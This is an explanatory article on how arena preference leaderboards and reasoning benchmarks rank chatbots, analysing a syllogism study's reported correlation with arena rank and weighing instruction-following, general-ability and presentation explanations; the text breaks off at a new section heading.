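# Do human preference rankings of chatbots track reasoning accuracy, and what would a strong correlation mean?

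## How arena rankings and reasoning scores are made

Arena leaderboards and reasoning benchmarks are two common ways of ranking chatbots. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to reply to whatever a user types (the prompt). An arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to calculate a score for each model, called its arena rating, and a model's position when sorted by rating is its arena rank. In a reasoning benchmark, researchers give every model the same problems, each with a known right answer, and the share that a model solves is its reasoning accuracy. The two methods often put models in much the same order, and there are competing explanations of why.

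The best-known arena opened on 24 April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project led from the University of California, Berkeley. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, published its first leaderboard nine days later. The project moved to its own website in September 2024 under the name LMArena, became an independent company in April 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes on some 50 models by January 2024. On 22 November 2026, the main text leaderboard had 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

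### From a prompt to a vote

Suppose a visitor types this puzzle: a 31-day month starts on a Friday, so how many full weekends does it have? Two answers appear side by side, with no names attached. One gives five and lists the dates. The other gives four, under a bold heading and with a friendly explanation. (Five is right: the Saturdays fall on the 2nd, 9th, 16th, 23rd and 30th, and a Sunday follows each of them within the month.)

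The visitor can now vote for the first answer, the second answer, "tie" or "both are bad", or continue the conversation before voting if neither answer stands out. Chiang and colleagues explain that the designers chose side-by-side comparison because a consistent marking scheme would be hard to impose on so many different people. Visitors ask their own questions and judge the answers by their own standards, and the site has no record of the right answer even where one exists.

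Arena reveals the models' names immediately after each vote. According to its *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the rankings, so that a brand's reputation cannot sway them. For the same reason, the original system filtered out conversations that named a model or its maker. Some of the anonymous models are unreleased versions that developers are testing under codenames. After each vote, the site draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

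### From votes to ratings

Raw win rates would be unfair because some models face stronger opponents than others. Chatbot Arena first corrected for this with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game. In December 2023, the research group behind the site switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes at once. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the switch made ratings much more stable and their margins of error more precise.

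The Bradley–Terry model gives each chatbot a single number, its strength ξ. The probability that model A wins a vote against model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

Two models of equal strength each have a ½ chance of winning. A program searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. It can compare two models that were never paired by using the opponents they share. The site more often shows pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most, and the fit reweights the votes to correct for that.

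For display, the leaderboard stretches these strengths onto the familiar chess scale, where the same formula reads, with ratings R:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If one model is rated 100 points above another, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.562. The higher-rated model should therefore win 1/(1 + 0.562), or about 64%, of the votes between the two. With a 200-point lead it should win about 76%, and with a 10-point lead about 51%.

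The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 50 points to every model's rating would leave each prediction unchanged, so a rating of 1500 has meaning only relative to the other models on the list. A 30-point gap can separate two excellent models or two poor ones. The "both are bad" button does collect an absolute judgement, but the formula has no natural way to use it, so anyone who analyses the votes has to decide how to count it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of 128,287 released comparisons, scores a tie as half a win and "both bad" as a loss.

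Ranking models by a single score also assumes that one number per model is enough to predict the result of every pairing. That may not hold, since people might usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Chiang and colleagues allow for this by calculating their margins of error with a method that, given enough votes, remains valid when the assumption fails.

### Why close ranks are often ties

Each rating comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in which votes were collected. More votes narrow the range. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the leaderboard from the Chinese news site IT之家, reported that in the last week of November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a rating of 1527 ± 10 from 4,255 votes. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked seventh with 1503 ± 3 from 84,109 votes.

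Arena prints a rank spread beside each rank, running from the best to the worst place the model could plausibly hold. The best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of this model's. Arena defines two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

In a version of Arena's table from 18 November, the model in 24th place, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a rating of 1485 ± 10 and a rank spread of 9 to 50. The eight models from third to tenth place were all tied with one another under Arena's rule. A reported climb to sixth place may therefore be due only to a few hundred new votes.

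The ratings at the top of the list were very close. In IT之家's late-November table, the first ten models ranged from 1527 down to 1501. Under the formula, that 26-point gap means the leader should win about 54% of its votes against the model in tenth place. IT之家 reported an even smaller gap, 15 points, in early September. An arena can more easily tell the leader apart from models much further down. The model in 310th place on 18 November had a rating of 1277, and the leader should win about 81% of its votes against it.

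### Separate rankings for separate kinds of prompt

Besides the overall list, Arena publishes rankings for mathematics, instruction following, coding, creative writing, "hard prompts", individual languages and several occupations. It sorts the prompts by category and refits the ratings for each category using only the votes on those prompts.

Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* gives the criteria for its prompt categories. A mathematics prompt must require calculation or deduction, such as differentiating a particular polynomial. "Explain what a derivative is" does not qualify. Instruction following means meeting a prompt's explicit requirements, including its format and constraints. Arena's example is a request for three paragraphs about dogs with exactly five adjectives in each, followed by a bulleted list of three care tips. One prompt can belong to several categories.

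Because Arena has millions of prompts to sort, it uses a language model with a checklist for the harder categories. When Arena tested its creative-writing sorter against another model's more careful labels, the sorter identified nearly all the creative prompts, but a third of the prompts it selected were not creative writing. Arena also compared the category rankings with one another. The instruction-following ranking agreed most closely with the overall ranking, though the differences between categories were fairly small.

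Splitting the votes by category makes the ratings less precise. In one category table from Arena, the first-place model had only 1,022 votes, a rating of 1544 ± 19 and a rank spread of 1 to 13. Categories group votes by prompt and don't change how answers are judged. First place in mathematics means that people who asked mathematical questions preferred that model's answers, which were checked only if the voters checked them.

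### From answers to accuracy

A reasoning benchmark scores a model's answers against an answer key. Chiang and colleagues classify evaluations by whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and whether answers are judged by human preference or against a known right answer. Their arena uses fresh questions and human preference. The typical reasoning benchmark, such as GSM8K, a well-known collection of school mathematics problems, has fixed questions with known right answers.

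When such a benchmark includes a problem like the weekend puzzle, a program sends every model the same text, usually with an instruction to reason step by step and finish in a set form, such as "The answer is" and a number. The model writes its reasoning and its conclusion. A second program then extracts the final answer, often by searching for the set phrase and taking whatever follows or, if that fails, taking the last number in the reply. It converts the answer to a standard form, so that "5", "5.0" and "five" count as the same, and compares it with the key. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The model's accuracy is its total score divided by the number of problems.

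The extraction step can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Suppose a model solves the puzzle but writes, "There are five full weekends, the last on the 30th and 31st." A program that takes the last number in the reply will extract 31 and score the answer as wrong, even though the model's only mistake was not following the format. Researchers can reduce these errors with a more forgiving program or an LLM judge (a second language model that reads the reply and grades it), but accuracy on many benchmarks still reflects some instruction following as well as reasoning.

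Scores can also overstate reasoning ability, because a program that checks only the final answer gives full credit for a lucky guess or for bad reasoning that reaches the right number. On a test where each answer is either "valid" or "invalid", pure guessing earns about 50%. Accuracy, like ratings, also has sampling error. A model that solves 80% of 200 problems has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way, which is easily enough for it to swap ranks with a model that has a similar score.

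### Comparing the two orders

Ratings and accuracies are on different scales, so researchers usually compare the orders they produce. The standard tool is the Spearman correlation, written ρ (rho), a number from −1 to 1 for how far two orderings of the same models agree. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. To calculate it, rank the *n* models on each measure, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and put the squares of the differences into this formula, which holds when there are no exact ties:

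$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here are five invented models.

| Model | Arena rating | Arena rank | Accuracy | Accuracy rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1503 | 1 | 88% | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1500 | 2 | 91% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1460 | 3 | 74% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1425 | 4 | 60% | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 1390 | 5 | 66% | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 4, and six times that is 24. With five models, the denominator is 5 × (5² − 1) = 120, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

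With only five models, chance alone could produce this apparently strong agreement. If the accuracies were unrelated to the ratings and fell in a random order, ρ would still reach 0.8 or more about once in 15 tries. Small changes in the ratings can also shift ρ considerably. Models A and B are three points apart in the arena, well within the usual margin of error, and if a few more votes swapped them, ρ would rise to 0.9. ρ also ignores the size of the gaps between ratings, so the three points between A and B count as much as the 40 between B and C.

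The sign of the correlation depends on how the two measures are numbered. In the table, both columns are ranks with 1 for the best model, so agreement gives a positive ρ. Some researchers instead correlate arena rank with accuracy itself. Good models then have a low rank number and a high accuracy score, so ρ for the same five models becomes −0.8. When only one of the measures is a rank with 1 as the best place, a strongly negative correlation means that the models people prefer are also the more accurate ones.

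The visitor with the weekend puzzle could still have voted for "four", the friendly answer with the bold heading, and that vote would have counted as much as any other. A benchmark would have given the same answer a zero. Since arena votes record which answer people prefer and benchmarks record whether an answer is right, it isn't obvious why the two should agree.

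## The syllogism study and its instruction-following explanation

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 language models on syllogisms, the short two-premise arguments that Aristotle first described. The study mainly examined whether models reason like people, but a few sentences compare its results with arena ranks and report a strong correlation. The paper attributes this correlation to arenas and reasoning benchmarks both rewarding models for doing exactly what they are told.

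### What the models had to do

A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so a valid syllogism can have false premises. One example from the study is "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk." This is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though it is false. Another example concludes that roses are flowers because all flowers need water and roses need water. Its conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since many things that need water aren't flowers. People often get such problems wrong by judging whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows from the premises, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

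Poddar and colleagues started with 40 syllogisms and made three more variants of each: one with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. Of the 160 problems, 76 were valid and 84 invalid, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would score 52.5%.

The prompt defined a syllogism as correct if the conclusion follows from the premises and incorrect otherwise, and it required a reply of exactly one word, "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers tried four prompting strategies: no worked examples, one example, four examples, and no examples but an instruction to think step by step. The step-by-step prompt still required a one-word reply, so a model that followed it literally could not write out its steps unless it could reason before the visible answer.

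The researchers ran each strategy at three temperatures, settings that control how random a model's word choices are. At temperature zero they took a single answer. At 0.5 and 1 they collected up to ten answers and used the majority verdict, stopping early if the first five agreed. With 12 combinations of strategy and temperature, each model gave 1,920 final verdicts.

### Accuracy and arena rank

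The average accuracy was 81.7%, but few models were near it. Six scored above 95%, five scored below 70%, and three fell in between. The table lists each model's accuracy and its overall rank on Arena on 22 November 2026. Where Arena listed several versions of a model, the table uses the rank of the highest-ranked one.

| Model | Syllogism accuracy | Arena rank (of 427) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 161 |
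| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 278 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 95 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.0% | 132 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 96.0% | 140 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 144 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9% | 199 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 79.4% | 174 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | 208 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 274 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 211 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 354 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 380 |
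| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.9% | 409 |

The weakest model did slightly worse than a program that always printed "incorrect". Larger models did not always score higher. GPT-OSS-20B, with about 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), beat Llama 3.3 70B, with about 70 billion, by 30 points. Temperature made almost no difference. Including four worked examples lowered average accuracy from 82.7% to 79.1%, while telling the models to think step by step had no clear effect.

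Poddar and colleagues then compared accuracy with rank on LMArena, as Arena was called at the time. For 12 of their 14 models, they found ρ = −0.825 (p = 0.001). The correlation is negative because the best rank is 1, so more accurate models tended to rank better. The rest of this section reports such agreement as a positive correlation.

### The case for instruction following

Poddar and colleagues suggest that models good at following instructions are also good at formal reasoning, probably because "both require precise adherence to explicit rules". They treat a model's arena rank as a measure of how well it follows instructions.

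This explanation is quite plausible. The study's prompt includes an explicit instruction to decide whether the conclusion follows. To answer the whale problem correctly, a model has to set aside what it has learned about whales. A model that slips into the more familiar task of judging whether a statement is true will get the problem wrong, even if it could have worked out the logic. Arena visitors also make explicit requests, such as for three paragraphs or a reply in French, and a model that doesn't follow them will tend to lose votes. Following instructions closely could therefore raise a model's place in both rankings. Arena's own comparison of its category rankings also supports this explanation, since the instruction-following ranking agreed most closely with the overall one.

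Another of the study's results also fits the instruction-following explanation. When the researchers rescored the same verdicts by whether each conclusion was believable, the best models got only about 52%. Poddar and colleagues interpret this as a struggle to judge plausibility, but the prompt never asked about plausibility. The two answer keys agree on 82 of the 160 problems, so a model that followed the prompt with perfect logic would score 51% on believability, close to what the best models scored.

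The study also found evidence of belief bias in 12 of the 14 models, which did better when logic and believability pointed to the same verdict than when they conflicted. The average gap across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points, and more accurate models tended to have smaller gaps. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest, scoring 82.0% on the aligned problems and 35.2% on the conflicting ones. At first reading, these results further support the instruction-following explanation, because they suggest that weak models ignore the rule and judge conclusions by believability.

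Much of the measured belief bias is probably a preference for one of the two answer words. The researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so 64 of the 82 aligned problems are invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 conflicting ones. A program that always printed "incorrect" would therefore score 78% on the aligned problems and 26% on the conflicting ones, a gap of 52 points, without having any beliefs. Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like that program, recognising only 16.2% of the valid syllogisms as valid. Gemma 3 27B tended the other way, accepting 93.1% of the valid syllogisms and many invalid ones, and it did better on the conflicting problems.

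### Where rules could affect the score

Instruction following can also affect the accuracy scores through the one-word format. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking was almost always right when it answered "correct", but it recognised only 42.8% of the valid syllogisms. It may have applied logic too strictly, and it may also have sometimes failed to give a readable verdict. At the higher temperatures, the procedure settles ties as "invalid", so if the first five replies were all unreadable, it would stop at zero to zero and count the verdict as "incorrect". Poddar and colleagues don't report how many replies were unreadable, so it's hard to say how much of the lost accuracy was due to formatting.

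A syllogism test may leave some of its rules unstated. For example, in traditional logic, the premises "all unicorns are white" and "all unicorns have horns" lead to the conclusion "some white things have horns", because "all unicorns" implies that unicorns exist. In modern logic the conclusion doesn't follow, because there may be no unicorns. The study uses the modern definitions, but its prompt does not specify which convention to use.

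Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, used syllogisms to test models on this difference. They found that larger models shift towards modern logic, and that thinking before answering speeds up the shift. If any of the 160 problems depend on the convention, stronger models could score higher by sharing an assumption with the answer key, without following any stated rule more closely.

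The bigger gap in the argument is that Poddar and colleagues never measured instruction following. They measured syllogism accuracy and took arena rank from the leaderboard, then described the rank as "instruction following quality". But a visitor may vote for an answer because it followed the request, showed more knowledge, sounded warmer or had a clearer layout. The correlation shows that something connects the two rankings. Showing that instruction following is the link would require measuring it separately, as some later work does.

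### How much 12 models can show

The p-value of 0.001 means that if accuracy and arena rank were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would turn up in about one in a thousand samples of 12 models. This is evidence only that the two are related, which is hardly surprising in a sample that runs from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The strength of the relationship is more useful to know, but 12 models give only a rough estimate of it.

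The usual way to get a margin of error for a correlation is to convert it to a scale on which chance variation is roughly symmetrical:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

For ρ = 0.825, z is 1.172. Its standard error, a measure of chance variation, is 1/√(n − 3), which is 1/3 for 12 models. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.519 to 1.826, which converts back to a correlation between 0.48 and 0.95.

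This formula was designed for ordinary correlations between measurements. A common adjustment for rank correlations uses a larger standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2/2}{n-3}}$$

That comes to 0.386 and widens the interval, which now runs from 0.39, where arena rank would be a poor guide to syllogism accuracy, to 0.96, where the two orders would be nearly the same.

Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because both formulas treat the models as independent draws. Meta and Google each made four of the 14 models, and models from one company often share data and training methods. Meta's four Llama models also have four of the five lowest accuracies. Another small Llama would add less information to the sample than a model from a new developer.

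### Two clusters can look like one trend

A high ρ can also come from a sample that splits into strong and weak models, even if arena rank does not predict accuracy rank within either group. For example, six strong models could take the first six places in both rankings and six weak models the last six, while the two rankings are unrelated within each group.

For two random orders of *n* models, the average squared difference between a model's two ranks is (n² − 1)/6. With six models that is 35/6, or about 5.83. Over all 12 models, the squared differences add up to 70 on average, so the expected correlation is roughly

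$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 70}{12 \times (12^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{420}{1716} \approx 0.76$$

If the arena could only separate strong models from weak ones, ρ would still reach 0.825 or higher by chance about one time in five. A correlation of the size that Poddar and colleagues found is therefore quite compatible with such an arena.

In the November 2026 rankings, voter preference closely tracks accuracy among the eight models below 95% accuracy (ρ = 0.95). Much of this agreement comes from the Llama models, which get worse on both measures as they get smaller. But among the six most accurate models, ρ is −0.37, so the models voters preferred tended to be slightly less accurate.

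With six models, a correlation of −0.37 could easily be chance. The test was also too easy to rank its best models reliably. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about 8 wrong verdicts out of 1,920, and GLM-4.6, three places lower, gave about 19. Each model's verdicts were not independent either, since they covered the same 160 problems 12 times. The study therefore can't show whether voters' preferences track reasoning among those six models.

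### The exception in the data

Poddar and colleagues don't name the two models they left out of the correlation or list the arena ranks they used. These details matter because the result changes with the inclusion of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that was second of the 14 in accuracy but 11th of the 14 in Arena's November 2026 order. Using those ranks, ρ is 0.73 with all 14 models and 0.93 without GPT-OSS-20B.

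The published ρ of 0.825 can be partly checked by working out which rankings could produce it. With 12 models and no ties, the squared rank differences must add up to exactly 50. If GPT-OSS-20B is one of the 12, its arena and accuracy ranks differ by at least seven places whichever models are missing, which contributes at least 49. The models that rank above it in the arena but below it in accuracy push the total well past 50. Trying every possible pair of omitted models gives a ρ between 0.57 and 0.76 with GPT-OSS-20B included, and between 0.92 and 0.99 without it.

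Neither range contains 0.825, so the researchers must have used ranks that put the models in a somewhat different order. The year that has passed since the study is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from January 2026, a month after the paper appeared, has the 12 models other than the two Qwens in the same order as the November list. The researchers may have used an older table or a category ranking, or matched some names to different versions. Whatever the reason, one model can change the result from a fairly strong correlation to a nearly perfect one.

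GPT-OSS-20B also fits the instruction-following explanation poorly. In Arena's table of 5 December 2025, nine days before the paper appeared, it was rated 1318 ± 6, almost the same as Llama 3.3 70B at 1319 ± 3. Arena's formula predicts an even split of votes between them, yet GPT-OSS-20B judged 99.5% of the syllogisms correctly and Llama 69.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated 1451, should win about 68% of its votes against GPT-OSS-20B, although their accuracies differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

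If near-perfect syllogism scores show precise adherence to rules, and such adherence wins votes, GPT-OSS-20B should have ranked far higher. One plausible reply is that arena visitors make many kinds of request, and a model can be excellent at one-word verdicts and mediocre at the rest. But that would make syllogism scores a poor measure of general instruction following, whereas the explanation assumes that models with high syllogism scores also follow instructions well in general.

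## Two other explanations: general ability and presentation

Other researchers have also found that chatbots with high arena ratings reason more accurately, but they explain it differently. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on inferences that involve words such as "if" and "might". Accuracy correlated with arena rating at 0.81, almost the same as in the syllogism study. It also correlated with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at 0.85 and with GSM8K at 0.75. The paper presents these results as support for a link between logical reasoning and general ability.

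Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering*, compared arena ratings with accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions. They found a moderate correlation, stronger among larger models, and suggested that it arose because voters like fluent, well-structured answers. The three papers offer three explanations for much the same finding, and none tested its explanation against the other two.

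### General ability

Developers make models stronger mainly by using more computing power, better data and better training methods, which help with nearly everything. A stronger model solves more syllogisms, writes better code, gets fewer dates wrong and misunderstands fewer questions, so arena visitors vote for it more often. Any two sensible measures will therefore put models in much the same order, even if they have nothing else in common. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and reading scores are correlated because older children have bigger feet and read better.

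In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a single factor, general intelligence, to explain the pattern. AI researchers have since found a similar pattern in chatbots.

*Benchmark scores are well correlated*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares 15 benchmarks from the group's database, chosen so that any two had at least five models in common. The Spearman correlation between models' scores on two benchmarks averaged 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. A model's rank in coding is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a mathematics test as its rank on another mathematics test would be.

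Some of these correlations are probably high because the models were released years apart. One of Epoch's benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and a model released years after another will do better on almost any measure. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from others.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Krakauer then tried to remove the effect of time by using a straight-line trend to predict each model's score from its release date, and subtracting that prediction from the actual score. A single factor still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation. Models that scored above the trend on one benchmark usually did so on the others too, so the pattern isn't only due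 to newer models beating older ones.

Larger samples give similar results. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that rose with model size, though with diminishing gains. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that this factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

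Arena ratings also follow general ability, though less closely. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 benchmarks into one capability score for 26 chat models. Arena rating had a correlation of 0.62 with this score, and nearly the same correlation with the amount of computation used to train each model. They discuss the argument that "humans prefer smarter models". Their score captured 70.8% of the variation in the benchmarks, which implies that a typical benchmark had a correlation of about 0.84 with it (the square root of 0.708). Arena ratings therefore seem to include more variation unrelated to general ability than typical benchmark scores do. Still, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) treats arena rating as one of two alternative measures of a model's general capability.

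A general factor can come from one skill or from several separate ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all.

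Epoch found some evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern in its data. Anthropic's Claude models were better at tasks that involve operating a computer than their general level would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. In such a world, a model's arena rating and reasoning score could diverge whenever its developer works on one and neglects the other. That might explain why GPT-OSS-20B was nearly perfect on syllogisms but did poorly in the arena.

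### How much correlation a common cause can explain

If age explains the link between shoe size and reading, the link should disappear among children of the same age. Partial correlation applies the same idea to numbers. It is the correlation left between two measures once a third is held constant. For arena rating *x*, syllogism accuracy *y* and general ability *g*, the formula is

$$r_{xy\cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

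The product in the numerator, r<sub>xg</sub> × r<sub>yg</sub>, is the correlation the two measures would have if general ability were the only link between them. The denominator rescales what is left after subtracting this product, to account for the variation that general ability explains.

Suppose that arena rating and syllogism accuracy each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. With no other link, their correlation with each other would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The syllogism study found 0.825, so the partial correlation is

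$$\frac{0.825 - 0.81}{\sqrt{(1-0.81)(1-0.81)}} = \frac{0.015}{0.19} \approx 0.08$$

General ability would then explain almost the whole result, leaving very little for instruction following or anything else. But if both correlations with general ability are 0.8, the expected correlation falls to 0.64 and the partial correlation rises to 0.185/0.36, or about 0.51. A small change in the assumed correlations can therefore greatly change how much of the result general ability leaves unexplained.

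Poddar and colleagues didn't measure general ability, so the right values are unknown. A correlation of 0.9 is realistic for some benchmarks. Epoch AI builds an overall index from its benchmarks, and the median correlation between a benchmark and the index is 0.9, although including a benchmark in the index raises that correlation.

A correlation of 0.9 looks too high for arena ratings. Ren and colleagues reported 0.62, and *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) more recently reported 0.72 between Epoch's index and ratings of 38 models on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. If general ability correlates at 0.72 with arena rating and 0.9 with syllogism accuracy, the partial correlation is about 0.59. With 0.62 in place of 0.72, it is about 0.78. On these figures, general ability would explain much of the agreement but not all of it.

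But those figures come from other sets of models, and the syllogism study's sample was unusually varied. A wider range of ability tends to raise all three correlations. Benchmark scores are also imperfect measures of general ability, so controlling for them removes only part of its effect. The rest can look like a separate link between preference rankings and reasoning accuracy.

The small sample adds more uncertainty. Leaving out one model, GPT-OSS-20B, raises the correlation in the November 2026 order from 0.73 to 0.93. If both correlations with general ability stayed at 0.9, the partial correlation would be −0.42 with that model and 0.63 without it.

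The choice of tests also affects what is left after general ability is removed. When Krakauer removed the general factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them turned negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath general ability. But the factor was close to a simple average of the same five scores, and once that average is subtracted, each model's scores above it must roughly balance those below it. With five equally variable tests, this alone gives an average correlation of −1/4. A fair test of the arena result would therefore measure general ability with benchmarks other than the one being explained.

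Even a partial correlation of zero would not rule out instruction following as an explanation, because more capable models may win votes partly by following instructions well. To separate the two explanations, researchers need models that are similar in general ability but differ in how well they follow instructions, or the reverse.

### Presentation

According to the presentation explanation, arena visitors mostly can't tell whether an answer is right, or don't check, so they vote for the answer that looks more complete, clear and confident. If so, arena ratings correlate with accuracy only as long as accurate models happen to write that way.

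In their essay *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They also conclude that preference leaderboards measure "the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users on typical queries". Their main evidence is that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This practice can inflate a rating, but it doesn't show that voters rewarded persuasiveness.

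Goedecke's *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* gives a better reason to expect this. It was easy to see that GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5, because it solved harder problems and got confused less often. Beyond that level, people often lack the knowledge to judge. Goedecke asked an arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India, got two long answers that broadly agreed but emphasised different points, and couldn't tell which was better. In such cases, length and a friendly tone can easily decide the vote. If Goedecke is right, votes should separate weak models from strong ones but be a poor guide to which strong model reasons best.

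Surge AI, a company that runs a competing leaderboard, states the view more bluntly: "Confidence beats accuracy." In one example, a voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan has just over half the area. Surge reviewed 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It doesn't say how many of those disagreements were about facts, and people can reasonably disagree about which of two correct answers is better.

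In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) makes the milder claim that voters tend to favour features such as bulleted lists, which may have little to do with the quality of the underlying model.

Some votes can hardly be about accuracy. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found more than 1,000 arena prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner for 79% of these prompts, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues regard many of these choices as arbitrary. The greeting votes support the presentation explanation only if voters consistently preferred a certain kind of greeting, because arbitrary votes would add noise without helping any particular model.

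An early experiment shows more directly how approval can differ from accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better. Yet training on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers did not improve scores on tests of knowledge and coding, and sometimes lowered them. On one technical question about machine learning, ChatGPT and the best imitator both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct while the imitator's was completely wrong.

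This is strong evidence that people can approve of answers for reasons other than accuracy, but the reason may not have been style. The imitators also became much better at following instructions, which could explain why raters approved of their answers. Ability still mattered, since raters gave higher marks to imitators built from larger models, which were also more accurate.

The presentation explanation also has to account for why arena ratings and accuracy agree so often. If votes depended only on style, and style were unrelated to accuracy, the correlation would be close to zero. Model size may link the two, since Arias-Duart and colleagues suggest that larger models write more coherently, and larger models usually know more. In the French arena, Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between how heavily a model formats its answers and its rating. Formatting may sway voters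 whatever the content, or stronger models may organise their answers more clearly as part of answering better. We can't separate these explanations using the votes alone. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that arena voters favoured longer and more structured answers, but also more factually correct ones, so votes may reflect both style and substance.

Presentation therefore explains what wins votes better than it explains why votes correlate with accuracy. Explaining the correlation also requires something that improves both writing and reasoning, most likely general ability. The two explanations still imply different results when a model's writing improves but its reasoning doesn't.

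### Where the predictions differ

The table shows what to expect if each explanation were the only correct one. "Agreement" means that models with higher arena ratings also reason more accurately.

| Situation | Instruction following | General ability | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of similar general ability | Agreement remains if some follow instructions better than others | Agreement mostly disappears | Agreement remains only if the more accurate models also write more persuasively |
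| Models matched on instruction following | Agreement mostly disappears | Agreement remains if some are more capable than others | Agreement remains only if the more accurate models also write more persuasively |
| Wrong but well-presented answers | They win only when they follow the request more closely | They usually lose to correct answers | They often win |
| Models trained to win votes | Ratings and accuracy rise together as instruction following improves | Ratings rise only if the model becomes more capable, so accuracy rises too | Ratings can rise while accuracy stays flat or falls |

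## How strong the correlation is across benchmarks and groups of models

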